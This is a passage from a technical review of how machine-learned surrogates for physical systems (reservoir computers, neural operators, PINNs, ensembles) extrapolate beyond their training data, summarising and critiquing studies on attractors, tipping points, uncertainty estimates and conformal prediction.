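Multistability causes a similar problem even when the parameter never changes. Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, studied models that learn a system's long-term behaviour from recorded trajectories. One sufficiently long trajectory is enough to learn the behaviour on the attractor if the system has only one. In a system with several attractors, each trajectory stays in the basin where it starts, and each basin has its own long-term statistics. Göring and colleagues therefore treat every basin missing from the training data as a new domain.

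The usual mean squared error is a poor test here. In a chaotic system, even a perfect model soon departs from the true trajectory because of tiny errors in the starting state, and the measure can also fail to register a missed attractor. Göring and colleagues define two other errors over a region U of starting states:

E_stat = ∫_U W(x) dx,  E_top = 1 − vol(U_ok)/vol(U)

The statistical error, W(x), compares the share of time that the true trajectory from x spends in each part of state space with the share that the model's trajectory spends there. It is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the probability in one distribution to obtain the other.

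For the topological error, U_ok contains the starting states from which the model predicts the right kind of attractor. The predicted Lyapunov exponents, which are the average rates at which neighbouring trajectories separate or converge, must have the right signs, and the largest must be close to its true value. The predicted attractor must also be close to the true one in state space.

If a model misses an attractor, both errors are provably proportional to the volume of that attractor's basin. In the illustration at μ = 0.25, with starting values from −1 to 1, a model that gets the attractor at 0.5 right but misses the one at −0.5 has a topological error of one half.

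Whether training data from some basins are enough to learn the others depends on the model class. Göring and colleagues call a problem strictly learnable if every model in the class with zero error on the training basins also has zero error on the rest. They prove that this condition holds for one class of models and fails for another.

Some models are equations built from a fixed list of terms. SINDy, one such method, looks for a few terms whose weighted sum fits the data. If the list includes the right terms, a single trajectory can determine the whole system, unless that trajectory also satisfies an algebraic equation. For example, if the trajectory stays on the circle x² + y² = 1, adding any multiple of x² + y² − 1 to the model doesn't change its fit, because that expression is zero on the circle.

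The other class contains all smooth systems, which is roughly what a large black-box network can represent. Infinitely many models in this class fit the training basins perfectly but still have an error above some fixed amount elsewhere. Intuitively, this is because the dynamics in an unseen basin can be changed without affecting the training basins. The theorem shows that a perfect fit doesn't guarantee generalisation, but whether training produces a model that generalises poorly has to be tested by experiment.

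Göring and colleagues ran their experiments mainly on the Duffing oscillator, which has two resting states. They trained three widely used types of black-box model, 50 times each, on four trajectories from one basin, and none of the types generalised to the other basin. More data from the same basin didn't help, but adding data from the other basin quickly did. SINDy succeeded when it was given the right list of terms. Without the cubic term, its model was at best locally correct, much like the linear model in the illustration.

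The networks could represent both basins, and did so when the training data covered both. Göring and colleagues took 20 networks that had learned both basins and retrained each one 20 times on data from only one. The error in that basin hardly changed, but in the other it rose about twentyfold. So ordinary training moved away from a good solution even when it started from one. They also found that untrained networks with the usual small random weights had only one resting state. Larger weights produced richer behaviour but made the networks almost impossible to train.

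### A black-box model that found the other attractor

Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025), in *Learning Beyond Experience*, got a different result on a Duffing system. They used a 75-node reservoir computer, a recurrent network whose internal connections are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. They trained it on ten trajectories, all from the basin of the attractor at x ≈ −3.16. It predicted the unseen attractor at x ≈ +3.16 and most of that attractor's basin.

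Whether training on one basin was enough depended on where the training trajectories started. Norton and colleagues drew the starting positions and velocities from a square around the origin. When the square reached about 7 or more in each direction, training on one basin worked as well as training on both. When it reached only 4, the model trained on one basin missed the second attractor and produced a false one near 1.11.

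A trajectory that starts far out swings between the two sides before it settles. The wide training set therefore covers much of the force law on the unseen side, even though no training trajectory settles in that basin.

The other test used a pendulum above three magnets, whose basins of attraction are finely interwoven. After training on 100 trajectories from one basin, a larger reservoir predicted the right magnet 67% of the time, compared with 47% for guessing the nearest magnet. It also predicted that the pendulum would keep moving in a small cycle around one magnet, when it actually comes to rest there.

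These results are compatible with the theorem. Norton and colleagues accept that dynamics in one part of state space don't determine the dynamics elsewhere, so the model must have some useful bias. They suggest that fitting the output weights by regularised linear regression favours simple solutions, but they leave the mathematics to later work.

### Anticipating a collapse

Other researchers have asked whether a network can predict what happens beyond a bifurcation if it receives the parameter as an input. Kong, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning prediction of critical transition and system collapse*, added such an input to a reservoir computer:

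r(t+Δt) = (1−α) r(t) + α tanh[A r(t) + W_in u(t) + W_p (p + p₀)],  v(t) = W_out r(t)

Here u is the measured state, r the network state, p the physical parameter and v the prediction for the next step. The constants α and p₀ and the matrices A, W_in and W_p are fixed in advance, and training fits only W_out. To make a forecast, one sets p to the value of interest and repeatedly feeds v back in as the next u.

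They studied a type of bifurcation called a boundary crisis, in which a chaotic attractor touches the edge of its own basin and ceases to exist. Past that point the system still moves chaotically for a while and then collapses. The training data came from three parameter values, all before the crisis:

| System | Training values | True critical value | Predicted critical value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
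| Ikeda map (light in an optical cavity), laser amplitude | 0.91, 0.94, 0.97 | 1.0027 | 1.00 ± 0.01 |
| Three-species food chain, carrying capacity | 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.99976 | 0.9997 ± 0.0004 |

For the food chain just past the critical value, the predicted average time before collapse was about 1,350, against a true value of 1,330. These results are averages over 500 or 1,000 random networks, and Kong and colleagues warn that any single network can be far off. The extrapolations are also short. The ±0.01 for the Ikeda map is nearly a third of the distance from the last training value to the crisis. Kong and colleagues say the error generally grows as the training values get further from the critical point.

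*Dynamics of reservoir computing for crises prediction* (Sisodia and Jalan, 2025) explains such successes through the fixed points of the trained network. Köglmayr and Räth also extrapolated past tipping points with next-generation reservoir computing (*Extrapolating tipping points and simulating non-stationary dynamics of complex systems*, 2023). Norton and colleagues class this variant with methods that constrain the form of the model, so their result is weaker evidence about black-box models.

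### Predicting what comes after

Patel and Ott (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Anticipate Tipping Points and Extrapolate to Post-Tipping Dynamics*, use "tipping point" only for an abrupt change in a system whose parameter drifts while it runs. They note that in earlier work on post-tipping behaviour, the training trajectories had typically visited most of the states that the system would occupy after tipping. They chose harder cases, in which the motion before the tipping point stays in a small part of state space. Their reservoir computer received only a signal that increased steadily with time, not the parameter itself.

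The main example was the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection, with a drifting parameter ρ. In training, ρ rose from about 154 to 162. The motion is periodic in that range and becomes chaotic near 166. The network predicted the change somewhat late, but it described the chaotic motion accurately.

When ρ rose only from 165.5 to 165.6 in training, the network predicted periodic motion forever, even though the training data were much closer to the transition. Adding random noise to the system itself fixed this, because the noise kept pushing the trajectory off its cycle, which gave the network data on the surrounding states.

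Noise also helped in the other systems. In a version of the Ikeda map where a small chaotic attractor suddenly expands, the predictions were reliable only if noise had caused occasional large excursions in the training data. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes flame fronts among other things, the network predicted a transition without noise but got the later motion wrong, and a little noise corrected this.

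The network failed on a hysteretic transition. In such a transition, the system jumps to a distant attractor that already existed, and it doesn't return when the parameter goes back to its value at the jump. The Lorenz system has a transition of this kind from rest to chaos at ρ ≈ 24.74. Without noise, the network predicted that the system would stay at rest. With noise, it predicted the loss of stability, but then its output diverged.

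Patel and Ott then combined the network with a Lorenz model in which two of the three coefficients were twice their true values. Neither part could make useful predictions alone, but together they predicted both the transition and the chaos after it, again with errors in timing.

From these cases they conjecture that data from before a tipping point will usually suffice to predict the later dynamics only if the transition is not hysteretic. A change to the earlier illustration shows why this is plausible. The equation

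dx/dt = μx + x³ − x⁵

also has a stable state at zero for negative μ. As μ passes zero, the system jumps far away, to about 1.1 or −1.1 at μ = 0.25. If μ then falls back to −0.2, the system stays near 0.85 or −0.85. The x⁵ term is what stops the growth, but within 0.1 of zero and with μ between −1 and −0.2, it is at most 0.05% of the linear term. A model could predict the loss of stability from such data, but it would have almost no information about where the system goes next.

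A surrogate's diverging output is also easy to mistake for a correct prediction of collapse. *RC Prediction* (2026), a software package for reservoir computers with a parameter input, includes tests to distinguish the two. Some methods aim only to warn of a transition. The model in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026), for example, uses short, noisy records to estimate how close a system is to a transition.

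### Which models can extrapolate

Success also depends on the type of network. Zhai, Grebogi and Lai (2026) trained 50 reservoir computers and 50 Transformers, the networks behind large language models, on data from the same three parameter values for each system (*Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?*). They made 20 forecasts with each model, raising the parameter until the model predicted a collapse or the search range ended.

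| System | True critical value | Reservoir computer | Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food chain | 0.99976 | 100% predicted collapse, at 0.99986 | 38%, at 1.150 |
| Power grid | 2.98983 | 100%, at 2.98983 | 0.1%, at 3.026 |
| Ikeda map | 1.0027 | 100%, at 1.0073 | 0% |

The Transformer usually continued the oscillations it had been trained on. It did predict some collapses for the food chain, but at a carrying capacity far too high to be useful as a warning. The paper's statement that Transformers "never predicted a single collapse" is therefore stronger than its own results support.

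Zhai and colleagues attribute the gap to architecture, since a reservoir computer is itself a dynamical system, while a Transformer maps a window of past values to the next one. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because the Transformers were already 4 to 13 times less accurate at the training values, and the researchers tuned the reservoirs to each system but used the same Transformer settings for all of them. They did try other Transformer designs and wider training ranges, without success. They also stress that neither type of model can predict the exact state after the collapse, because the training data contain nothing about it.

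Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, from the same group as Göring and colleagues, looked for the causes of failure in models that learn a whole family of systems. Such a model doesn't receive the physical parameter. It infers a number for each system, called a feature, which often turns out to track the parameter, and it adjusts its weights in proportion to that feature. One can then extrapolate the feature to new cases. Trede and colleagues found three problems with this:

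- A physical parameter usually affects only a few interactions, but the feature can change every weight. Spurious effects that are harmless in the training range grow in proportion to the parameter outside it. Their remedy is a penalty that keeps most of these effects at zero.
- A single feature controls both where the resting states are and how stable they are, although in real systems these can change at different rates. "Feature splitting" uses a separate feature for each.
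- A model that advances in time steps needs a curved dependence on the parameter even if the governing equation has a straight one. In the linear model above, a step of length Δt multiplies x by e^(μΔt), or about 1 + μΔt + μ²Δt²/2, and weights that vary in a straight line with μ can't reproduce the last term. Trede and colleagues have no remedy for this, but they derive a limit on how far one can extrapolate before the missing term exceeds a chosen tolerance.

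With the penalty, a model trained only on Lorenz systems that come to rest predicted the chaotic regime beyond ρ ≈ 24.74. Patel and Ott's network failed on this hysteretic transition without a physics model, so their conjecture has at least one exception. With feature splitting, models trained on the resting states of the Selkov oscillator, a two-variable chemical model, predicted the parameter values at which oscillations begin and stop. Giving an ordinary model two features without separating their roles did not have the same effect.

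The method assumes that the parameter enters the governing equation as a multiplier, or at least through a single function such as its square. The scaled Navier–Stokes equation satisfies this assumption because 1/Re multiplies the friction term, but a turbulent flow has far more variables than the Lorenz and Selkov systems.

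## What the training data determine and what the network supplies

If the training data don't determine a prediction, it depends on the network's design, its starting weights and the training method. For a linear model, one can work out exactly where the influence of the data ends. Queiruga, Gutman-Solo and Jiang (2026), in *Interpretability and Generalization Bounds for Learning Spatial Physics*, did this for the Poisson equation,

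−k u″(x) = f(x),  u(0) = u(1) = 0

which describes, among other things, how far a string with tension k sags under a load f. Sampling f and u on a grid turns them into vectors, and the true solution operator becomes a matrix A, with u = Af. The model is another matrix W, and gradient descent adjusts it to reduce the mean squared error. From starting weights W⁰, it converges to

W* = A U Uᵀ + W⁰ (I − U Uᵀ)

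The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the training inputs. Multiplying an input by UUᵀ keeps the part that is a weighted sum of training inputs, and multiplying by I − UUᵀ keeps the remainder. The trained model therefore applies the true operator to the first part and its starting weights to the remainder.

Training on an input f changes W by a multiple of (Af − Wf)fᵀ. This matrix maps every input perpendicular to f to zero, so training on f does not change the model's output for those inputs.

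### A two-dimensional example

Let A have rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and let every training input be a multiple of (1, 1). The table compares a model whose weights start at zero with one whose starting weights have rows (0.3, −0.1) and (0.2, 0.4).

| Input | True output | Model started from zero | Model started from other weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| (100, 100) | (300, 300) | (300, 300) | (300, 300) |
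| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.7, 1.4) |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0.4, −0.2) |

One example in any direction other than (1, 1) would be enough to correct every row of this table, while even a million more examples along (1, 1) would change nothing in it.

Distance from the convex hull of the training inputs does not predict accuracy here. If no training input has a greater length than (1, 1), the prediction at (100, 100) is exact even though that point is far outside the hull. The input (0.01, −0.01) is very close to the training data, but the error of the model that started from zero equals the entire true output there.

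### Twenty-five kinds of training data

Queiruga and colleagues then tested whether other models have the same limitation. They built 25 data sets for the Poisson equation, each with 10,000 examples on a grid of 22 points. In one set the forcings were random piecewise-linear functions. In the others they were polynomials, sines or cosines, with the number of terms, or the degree, ranging from one to eight. They trained each type of model on each set and tested it on the other 24.

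The linear model's error rose by a factor of up to about 10¹⁰ when the test forcings left the span of the training forcings. A model trained on sums of five sines was accurate on sums of three, but not the other way round. The results followed the pattern predicted by the theorem, although the theorem assumes plain gradient descent and the experiments used AdamW, a variant that rescales the step for each weight. Adding noise to the data raised the lowest errors from about 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻⁹ but did not change the pattern.

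| Model | Accuracy on simpler forcings of the same type |
| --- | --- |
| Linear | accurate for polynomials, sines and cosines |
| Deep linear (two matrices in a row) | accurate for sines and cosines, but not polynomials |
| Small neural network | inaccurate; it did well only on data like its own |
| DeepONet | mostly accurate, though less so than on its own data |
| Fourier neural operator | similar to DeepONet, but it didn't fit every training set well |
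| Physics-informed DeepONet | similar to DeepONet, but with errors of at least about 10⁻⁶ |

The last model was trained on the Poisson equation instead of on known solutions, but it still had the limitation because training applied the equation only to the forcings in the training set.

Piecewise-linear data worked much better, and the linear model recovered the whole operator from them. A piecewise-linear function can take any value at each grid point, so these forcings span every possible input on the grid. Polynomials of degree eight have only nine coefficients, which leaves 13 of the 22 dimensions undetermined. A finer grid makes this worse because the training forcings must then span more dimensions.

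How much the undetermined directions matter depends on the forcings the model is used for. Raising the degree of the training polynomials reduced the linear model's error on sines and cosines, because high-degree polynomials can approximate smooth waves closely. An engineer who works only with smooth loads may never notice that the model is wrong for jagged ones.

### Reading the Green's function from the weights

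The Green's function G(s, x) is the solution at x for a unit load concentrated at the point s. For the Poisson equation with k = 1, it equals x(1 − s) to the left of the load and s(1 − x) to the right, so its graph is a triangle with its peak at s. Queiruga and colleagues read it from a trained model with an input that is 1 at one grid point and 0 everywhere else. In the linear model, the output is a column of W.

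After training on cubic polynomials, W looked much like A, but its inverse looked nothing like A's. The theorem explains this, because cubics have four coefficients, so a model started from zero ends up with a matrix of rank four, which has no true inverse. After training on piecewise-linear data, the inverse of W had large entries only on the main diagonal and the two diagonals beside it. This is the usual three-point formula for a second derivative, so the differential equation can be read from the weights.

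The small neural network and the DeepONet also produced tent-shaped outputs after training on piecewise-linear data. After training on cubics, they produced nothing recognisable, despite low training errors. The Fourier neural operator showed the structure only faintly, and only after training on cosines with seven terms. The method is an easy check for linear equations, but a nonlinear equation has no single Green's function, because doubling the load does not necessarily double the response.

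### Richer data and a worse fit

More varied data can also make a fit worse. In another experiment, Queiruga and colleagues assumed the Poisson equation and fitted only k, estimating u″ with the three-point formula. That formula is exact if u is a cubic. For u = x⁴, it gives 12x² + 2Δx² instead of 12x², where Δx is the grid spacing, so the fitted k is slightly too low. They prove that, even with unlimited noiseless data, the error is zero only for constant and linear forcings and grows with the degree of the polynomial for higher-degree forcings.

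The error is roughly proportional to Δx², which is about 0.002 on their grid. The error is far smaller than the linear model's errors outside its span, so knowing the equation was still a large advantage.

A PINN that fitted k together with the solution showed the same trend. Queiruga and colleagues attribute the trend to the same mechanism, but a PINN differentiates its network exactly rather than with a three-point formula. A poorer fit to the more complicated solutions seems a more likely cause.

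### How networks continue beyond the data

In a nonlinear network, predictions outside the training data depend heavily on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its weighted inputs. The common ReLU function returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that ReLU networks become almost perfectly linear just outside the training range. Straight lines fitted to the predictions along rays from the origin explained over 99% of the variance. They also proved that, for two-layer networks in an idealised limit of infinite width, the slope along each ray approaches a constant.

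The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove that a network with one input and tanh or sigmoid activations approaches a constant exponentially fast as the input moves away from the training interval. The rate depends on the trained weights, so the theorem doesn't determine how far outside the interval the flattening starts.

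Suppose the drag on a vehicle is v² in suitable units, and the training data cover speeds v from 0 to 10. A ReLU network and a tanh network may both fit these data perfectly but make different predictions at v = 20, where the true drag is 400. A ReLU network that continues with the slope at the edge of the data predicts 300, while a tanh network that levels off soon after the edge predicts little more than 100.

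Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolated well when the activation function resembled the target. Tanh networks could extrapolate a tanh function if the training range was wide enough. Two-layer networks with a quadratic activation could extrapolate a quadratic function, but four-layer ones could not, because each extra layer raises the degree of the polynomial the network computes.

Dakhmouche and Gorji added together sigmoid networks of different depths, which reduced the mean squared error on an extrapolated sine wave from 1.17 to 0.08. The standard network was a weak baseline, since always predicting zero would give an error of at most 1. The change also reduced the error on a quadratic but quadrupled it on a tanh function. A sum of networks that each flatten out must also flatten out, so any improvement on a sine wave can extend only a limited distance beyond the training data.

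### Disagreement as a warning

Networks with the same design and the same data still differ in their random starting weights. Rowan trained ten such networks on each of three training ranges. They agreed inside the range and mostly disagreed outside it, however wide it was. These networks are not identifiable, meaning that the training data do not fix their parameters uniquely. (This is harmless if the alternatives are really the same model. In u = θ₁θ₂f, for example, only the product θ₁θ₂ matters.)

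An ensemble uses this disagreement by training several networks and treating a large spread in their predictions as a warning. Mouli, Maddix and colleagues (2024), in *Using Uncertainty Quantification to Characterize and Improve Out-of-Domain Learning for PDEs*, tested this on the heat equation with Fourier neural operators. They trained on diffusivities between 1 and 5 and tested on values between 7 and 8. The true solution stayed within three standard deviations of the ensemble's prediction, while the other methods they tried gave narrow error bands around wrong answers. The ensemble scored 0.05 on a measure of how poorly the estimated uncertainty tracks the error, and the others scored about 0.8.

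The ten networks' intermediate results differed from one another on every input. The last layer removed these differences for familiar inputs but not for unfamiliar ones, where they showed up in the predictions. Training ten networks takes a lot of computation, so Mouli and colleagues also built a single network with several output heads and trained the heads to produce different outputs. Its uncertainty scores were 2 to 70 times better than those of other methods that need little computation.

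But an ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share. If all runs of the linear model in the two-dimensional example start from zero, they all return (0, 0) for the input (1, −1), so the spread is zero even though the prediction is completely wrong. Ten ReLU networks could likewise all underestimate the drag at v = 20 by a similar amount.

The clearest evidence of such failures comes from interatomic potentials, surrogates for quantum-mechanical calculations of the energies and forces in a group of atoms. *Fast Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2022) warns that the members of an ensemble can share a bias and make the same wrong prediction with high confidence. In *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, Kahle and Zipoli (2021) found in four case studies that ensembles were often overconfident on unfamiliar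 data. In *On the Uncertainty Estimates of Equivariant-Neural-Network-Ensembles Interatomic Potentials* (2023), an ensemble trained on liquid silicon could not distinguish slightly inaccurate results from qualitatively wrong ones.

Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, built ensembles of 100 models in four different ways, trained them on several forms of carbon, and computed the energy of crystals that were increasingly stretched or compressed. As the crystals moved away from the training data, the spread of the predictions at first grew, though more slowly than the error. Further out, the spread levelled off or shrank while the error kept growing. For stretched diamond, the predicted energy flattened, although the true energy rises, and the spread stayed small.

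The networks used tanh activations, so Kurniawan and colleagues checked whether saturated units caused the spread to level off. In strongly compressed graphene, the last layer's units were stuck near −1 and 1. But they were also saturated near the normal spacing, where the predictions were good, so saturation can't be the whole explanation. The spread also levelled off in some tests of SchNet, a different type of network. A large spread is therefore a good reason to distrust a prediction, but a small one is weak evidence that the prediction is right.

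### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives error bands with a mathematical guarantee. The user runs the trained model on a separate calibration set with known answers and finds, for example, the error that 90% of the cases stay below. With a small correction for the size of the set, a band extending that far on either side of a new prediction contains the truth at least 90% of the time. The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution.

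This condition doesn't involve the training data. *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction* (2024) emphasises that the guarantee holds even where the model is extrapolating, provided the calibration cases come from the new conditions. The bands may be wide, but they are valid. However, someone who extrapolates usually has no known answers under the new conditions to use for calibration.

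With calibration data from the old conditions, the guarantee weakens. Stiller, Schneider and Hüllermeier (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Time-Dependent PDEs*, use a known lower bound, which with equal weights and many calibration cases is roughly

coverage ≥ 1 − α − d

Here α is the allowed failure rate, such as 10%, and d measures how much the data's distribution changes when the new case is swapped with a calibration case. The value of d is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two distributions don't overlap. Stiller and colleagues calculate d for a field that drifts at a constant rate and whose initial values vary independently from one grid point to the next. If the field drifts by a tenth of a standard deviation between calibration and use, their formula gives d = 0.06 for one grid point, 0.52 for 100 and 0.97 for 1,000. A 90% guarantee then falls to 84% for one grid point and 38%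 for 100, and no guarantee remains for 1,000.

Actual coverage can be better than this bound. Real fields also vary smoothly, so neighbouring points share much of the same information, and the guarantee usually weakens more slowly. Stiller and colleagues recommend asking for bands only in the part of the domain that matters.

A weighted version gives more influence to calibration cases that resemble the new one. It restores the guarantee if we know how much more likely each input is under the new conditions than under the old. Stiller and colleagues derive these ratios for linear equations with Gaussian initial states, but their guarantee doesn't extend to nonlinear equations. If the new case is too unfamiliar, the method returns an infinite band, which is useless but not misleading. In tests on simulated equations and three sets of measurements, including temperatures in Lake Maggiore, the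 weighted method was the only one of five that consistently reached the 90% target.

### Rowan's claim

Rowan argues that a model generalises only if it has the right form and identifiable parameters. The right form means that some setting of the parameters reproduces the governing law exactly, and no amount of data can make up for the wrong form. Identifiable parameters aren't enough either, since a straight line fitted to data from a quadratic has a unique best slope and intercept but still has the wrong form.

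Rowan applies the claim to four types of model, using a steady form of the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how a mixture separates into two phases:

κ∇²u + σu(1 − u²) + f = 0

| Model | What training fits | Can it match the law exactly? | Result outside the training region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibrated equation | the two constants κ and σ | yes | accurate |
| SINDy | the weights of nine candidate terms | yes, if the list includes the right terms | accurate |
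| Neural differential equation | a network that replaces the terms in u and its derivatives | no, according to Rowan | quickly goes wrong |
| Neural operator | a network from the forcing f to the solution u | no, according to Rowan | goes wrong, but less badly |

SINDy, short for "sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics", is used when the equation is unknown but probably has few terms. Rowan's list of candidate terms included u, u², u³ and the first and second derivatives, and a penalty pushed most of their weights to zero. The remaining terms form an ordinary equation that one can read and solve, but the list limits how good it can be, as Göring and colleagues found with the Duffing oscillator.

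A neural differential equation also produces an equation to solve, but it uses a network instead of a list of terms. Rowan assumes that physical laws consist of a few simple terms. A deep network nests nonlinear functions inside one another, so its form never quite matches such a law.

Rowan admits that there is no proof of the claim. The argument for it is that a model of the wrong form would need extraordinary luck to be right in a region where it had no training data. But Rowan's definition of generalisation allows a chosen error over a limited region, and approximate models can meet that standard without much luck. For example, Prandtl's formula for turbulent friction in smooth pipes contains a logarithm. A power law that matches it at Reynolds numbers of 10,000 and 20,000 has the wrong form, but it is only 0.6% too low at 30,000 and about a third too low at 10 million. A model of the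 wrong form can extrapolate only a limited distance, which depends on how much error is acceptable.

A theorem by Xu and colleagues is a problem for the requirement that the data identify the parameters. They consider a very wide two-layer ReLU network trained to fit a linear function of d variables, using 2d examples that point both ways along d perpendicular directions. Many settings of the weights fit these examples equally well but give different outputs elsewhere, yet gradient descent finds one that is correct for every input. Rowan could reply that gradient descent adds an implicit bias that makes the solution unique, but then the data identify the parameters only in combination with the training method. The black-box model of Norton and colleagues, which predicted an attractor absent from its training data, also seems to have relied on such a bias.

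Another experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that matching part of the law helps. They trained a graph neural network, which passes information between pairs of objects, to predict the motion of bodies under gravity. Given masses, positions and velocities, it extrapolated poorly to new masses and distances. They then gave it, for each pair of bodies, the quantity

m (x′ − x) / |x′ − x|³

where x is one body's position, and m and x′ are the other's mass and position. This adds no information, but the network now has only a nearly linear function to learn, and it extrapolated better.

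Partial structure doesn't always help, though. In Rowan's test, the neural differential equation did worse than the neural operator, even though its predictions, like the true system's behavior, come from solving an equation. Its network takes local values of u and its derivatives as inputs, and stronger forcings probably pushed those values beyond the range in the training data. If so, the model failed partly because the training data didn't cover those local values, and new forcings that keep u within its training range would test the model's form more fairly.

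Rowan's standard is easiest to defend when a model has to extrapolate to another regime. A single laminar measurement can determine the one constant in the laminar friction formula, 64/Re, but the formula fails once the flow becomes turbulent. The same measurement also determines the viscosity in the Navier–Stokes equation, which remains valid in both regimes. However, predicting the turbulent flow from that equation requires the computationally intensive simulation that the surrogate was meant to replace.

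## What a physics loss constrains

A PINN uses the governing equation only during training and then predicts from its fitted weights alone, whereas a numerical solver applies the equation at every step of every run. Whether a PINN's predictions obey the equation therefore depends on where training applied it and whether training succeeded there.

### One training step

As a small example, take the equation du/dt = −u with u(0) = 1, for times from 0 to 1. The true solution is e^(−t). Each training step goes like this:

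1. Pick collocation points, say 100 random times between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the network's output û at each one.
3. Compute the derivative dû/dt at the same points. Automatic differentiation does this by applying the chain rule through the network, so the derivative is exact for û, even if û is wrong.
4. Form the residual dû/dt + û at each point, square it and take the average.
5. Add the squared error in the starting value, (û(0) − 1)².
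6. Change all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this total.

In *Predictive Limitations of Physics-Informed Neural Networks in Vortex Shedding*, Chuang and Barba (2023) repeated such steps up to a million times for flow problems.

No step involves a time after t = 1. Suppose training ends with

û(t) = e^(−t) + 0.0001 e^(10(t−1))

Between 0 and 1 the error is at most 0.0001, and the total loss is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. But at t = 2 the network returns 2.34, and the true value is 0.14. Further training would shrink the extra term, but a faster-growing one could have the same low loss. (If a tanh network matched the true solution exactly over any interval, it would have to match it everywhere, because both functions are analytic. Training only ever gets close.)

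The trained network also represents only this one solution. Changing the initial condition to u(0) = 2 requires retraining the PINN, whereas a solver can simply be rerun with the new value.

### Predictions past the training range

Bonfanti, Santana and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization of PINNs outside the training domain*, describe their work as the first systematic study of the subject. They trained PINNs on parts of a one-dimensional Poisson problem whose solution is a sum of five sine waves. For each set-up, they trained 100 networks and measured how far past the training interval the error stayed below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.001, that distance was generally less than a quarter of the training interval's length, except for the shortest intervals, where a quarter is a tiny distance. Adding collocation points had no significant effect once there were enough to learn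 the solution. Outside the interval, very wide networks overshot and deep ones flattened out.

Fesser, Qiu and D'Amico-Wong (2023) studied extrapolation in time in *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*. They trained networks on four equations from t = 0 to t = 0.5 and tested them up to t = 1.

| Equation | Does the solution keep its shape? | Does a source term vary with time? | Accuracy after t = 0.5 |
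| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burgers | no | no | poor |
| Allen–Cahn | no | no | poor |
| Diffusion | yes, it only shrinks | yes | good |
| Diffusion–reaction | yes, it only shrinks | yes | nearly perfect |

For all four equations, the relative error grew exponentially after t = 0.5, even where it stayed small. On Burgers' equation, it averaged 0.3% inside the training range and 53% outside. Once a network fitted the training range well, adding layers, units or collocation points, training longer, or changing the activation function made no difference.

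A common suspicion was that PINNs extrapolate badly when the solution contains high frequencies. To test this, Fesser and colleagues compared the Fourier spectra of the true and predicted solutions, meaning the strengths of the sine waves that add up to the solution at a given time. Most of the error was at low frequencies. They also built solutions of the form

u(x, t) = e^(−t) Σⱼ sin(jx)/j

with up to 20 waves, all shrinking at the same rate. Large enough networks extrapolated these well. Networks designed to learn high frequencies did no better than ordinary ones on Burgers' equation, with errors of 54% to 80%. What did distinguish the two bad equations was that their spectra shift, so the balance between frequencies changes over time.

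This rule of thumb is useful, but it is based on four equations and some variants. In every successful case, the solution was a fixed shape multiplied by a decaying exponential, so the network only had to continue one smooth curve for another half unit of time. Making the decay faster increased the error, although the balance between frequencies stayed the same. A wave that travels without changing shape would be a good further test, because the strengths of its frequencies are constant while its value at each point keeps changing.

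The good results are also not evidence that the networks learned a law. In the two successful equations, the future depends on a source term that varies with time, and training applied that term only up to t = 0.5. If the source were switched off at that moment, the peak of the true solution of the diffusion equation would fall to about 0.004 by t = 1. The training would be the same, so the PINN would still predict about 0.37. The networks failed on Burgers and Allen–Cahn, where the equation and the state at t = 0.5 fully determine the later solution.

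Fesser and colleagues reduced the errors with transfer learning. They trained one network on Burgers' equation at three viscosities, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained that layer for a fourth viscosity on times up to 0.5. The average error after t = 0.5 was 82% lower than that of a network trained from scratch. But the first stage of training had covered times up to 1, so the frozen layers had already been trained on the later times at other viscosities. When the first stage also stopped at 0.5, the reduction was 51%, which is the fairer figure for extrapolation in time. Both versions fitted the training range less well than a network trained from scratch.

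### The physical parameter as an input

A PINN can cover a family of cases if the physical parameter μ is an extra input. Training then draws collocation points over space, time and the parameter. In the form given by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs*, the physics loss for an equation without a source term is

L_phys = (1/M) Σⱼ |R[û](xⱼ, tⱼ, μⱼ)|²

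where the residual R at each point uses that point's own value of μ. A network trained this way on Burgers' equation, with viscosities from 0.01 to 0.1, can return the solution for 0.05 in a single evaluation. For a viscosity of 0.001 it is in the same position as the earlier example at t = 2.

A physics loss is attractive because collocation points don't require known solutions. To cover turbulent flow, a surrogate trained only on data needs turbulent simulations, but one trained with a physics loss needs only collocation points at higher Reynolds numbers. In principle, sampling a wider range is enough to turn extrapolation into interpolation.

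A physics loss can replace solver data in some cases. *Physics-Informed Neural Operator for Learning Partial Differential Equations* tests a neural operator on a chaotic two-dimensional flow at a Reynolds number of 500. The operator had an error of 8.3% when trained on 800 solver runs without a physics loss, and 6.2% when trained with the physics loss on 2,200 starting states and no solver data. The physics loss can also supply detail that the data lack. For Burgers' equation, an operator trained on coarse data had an error of 3.8% on a grid four times as fine, and adding a physics loss on the fine grid lowered this to 0.4%.

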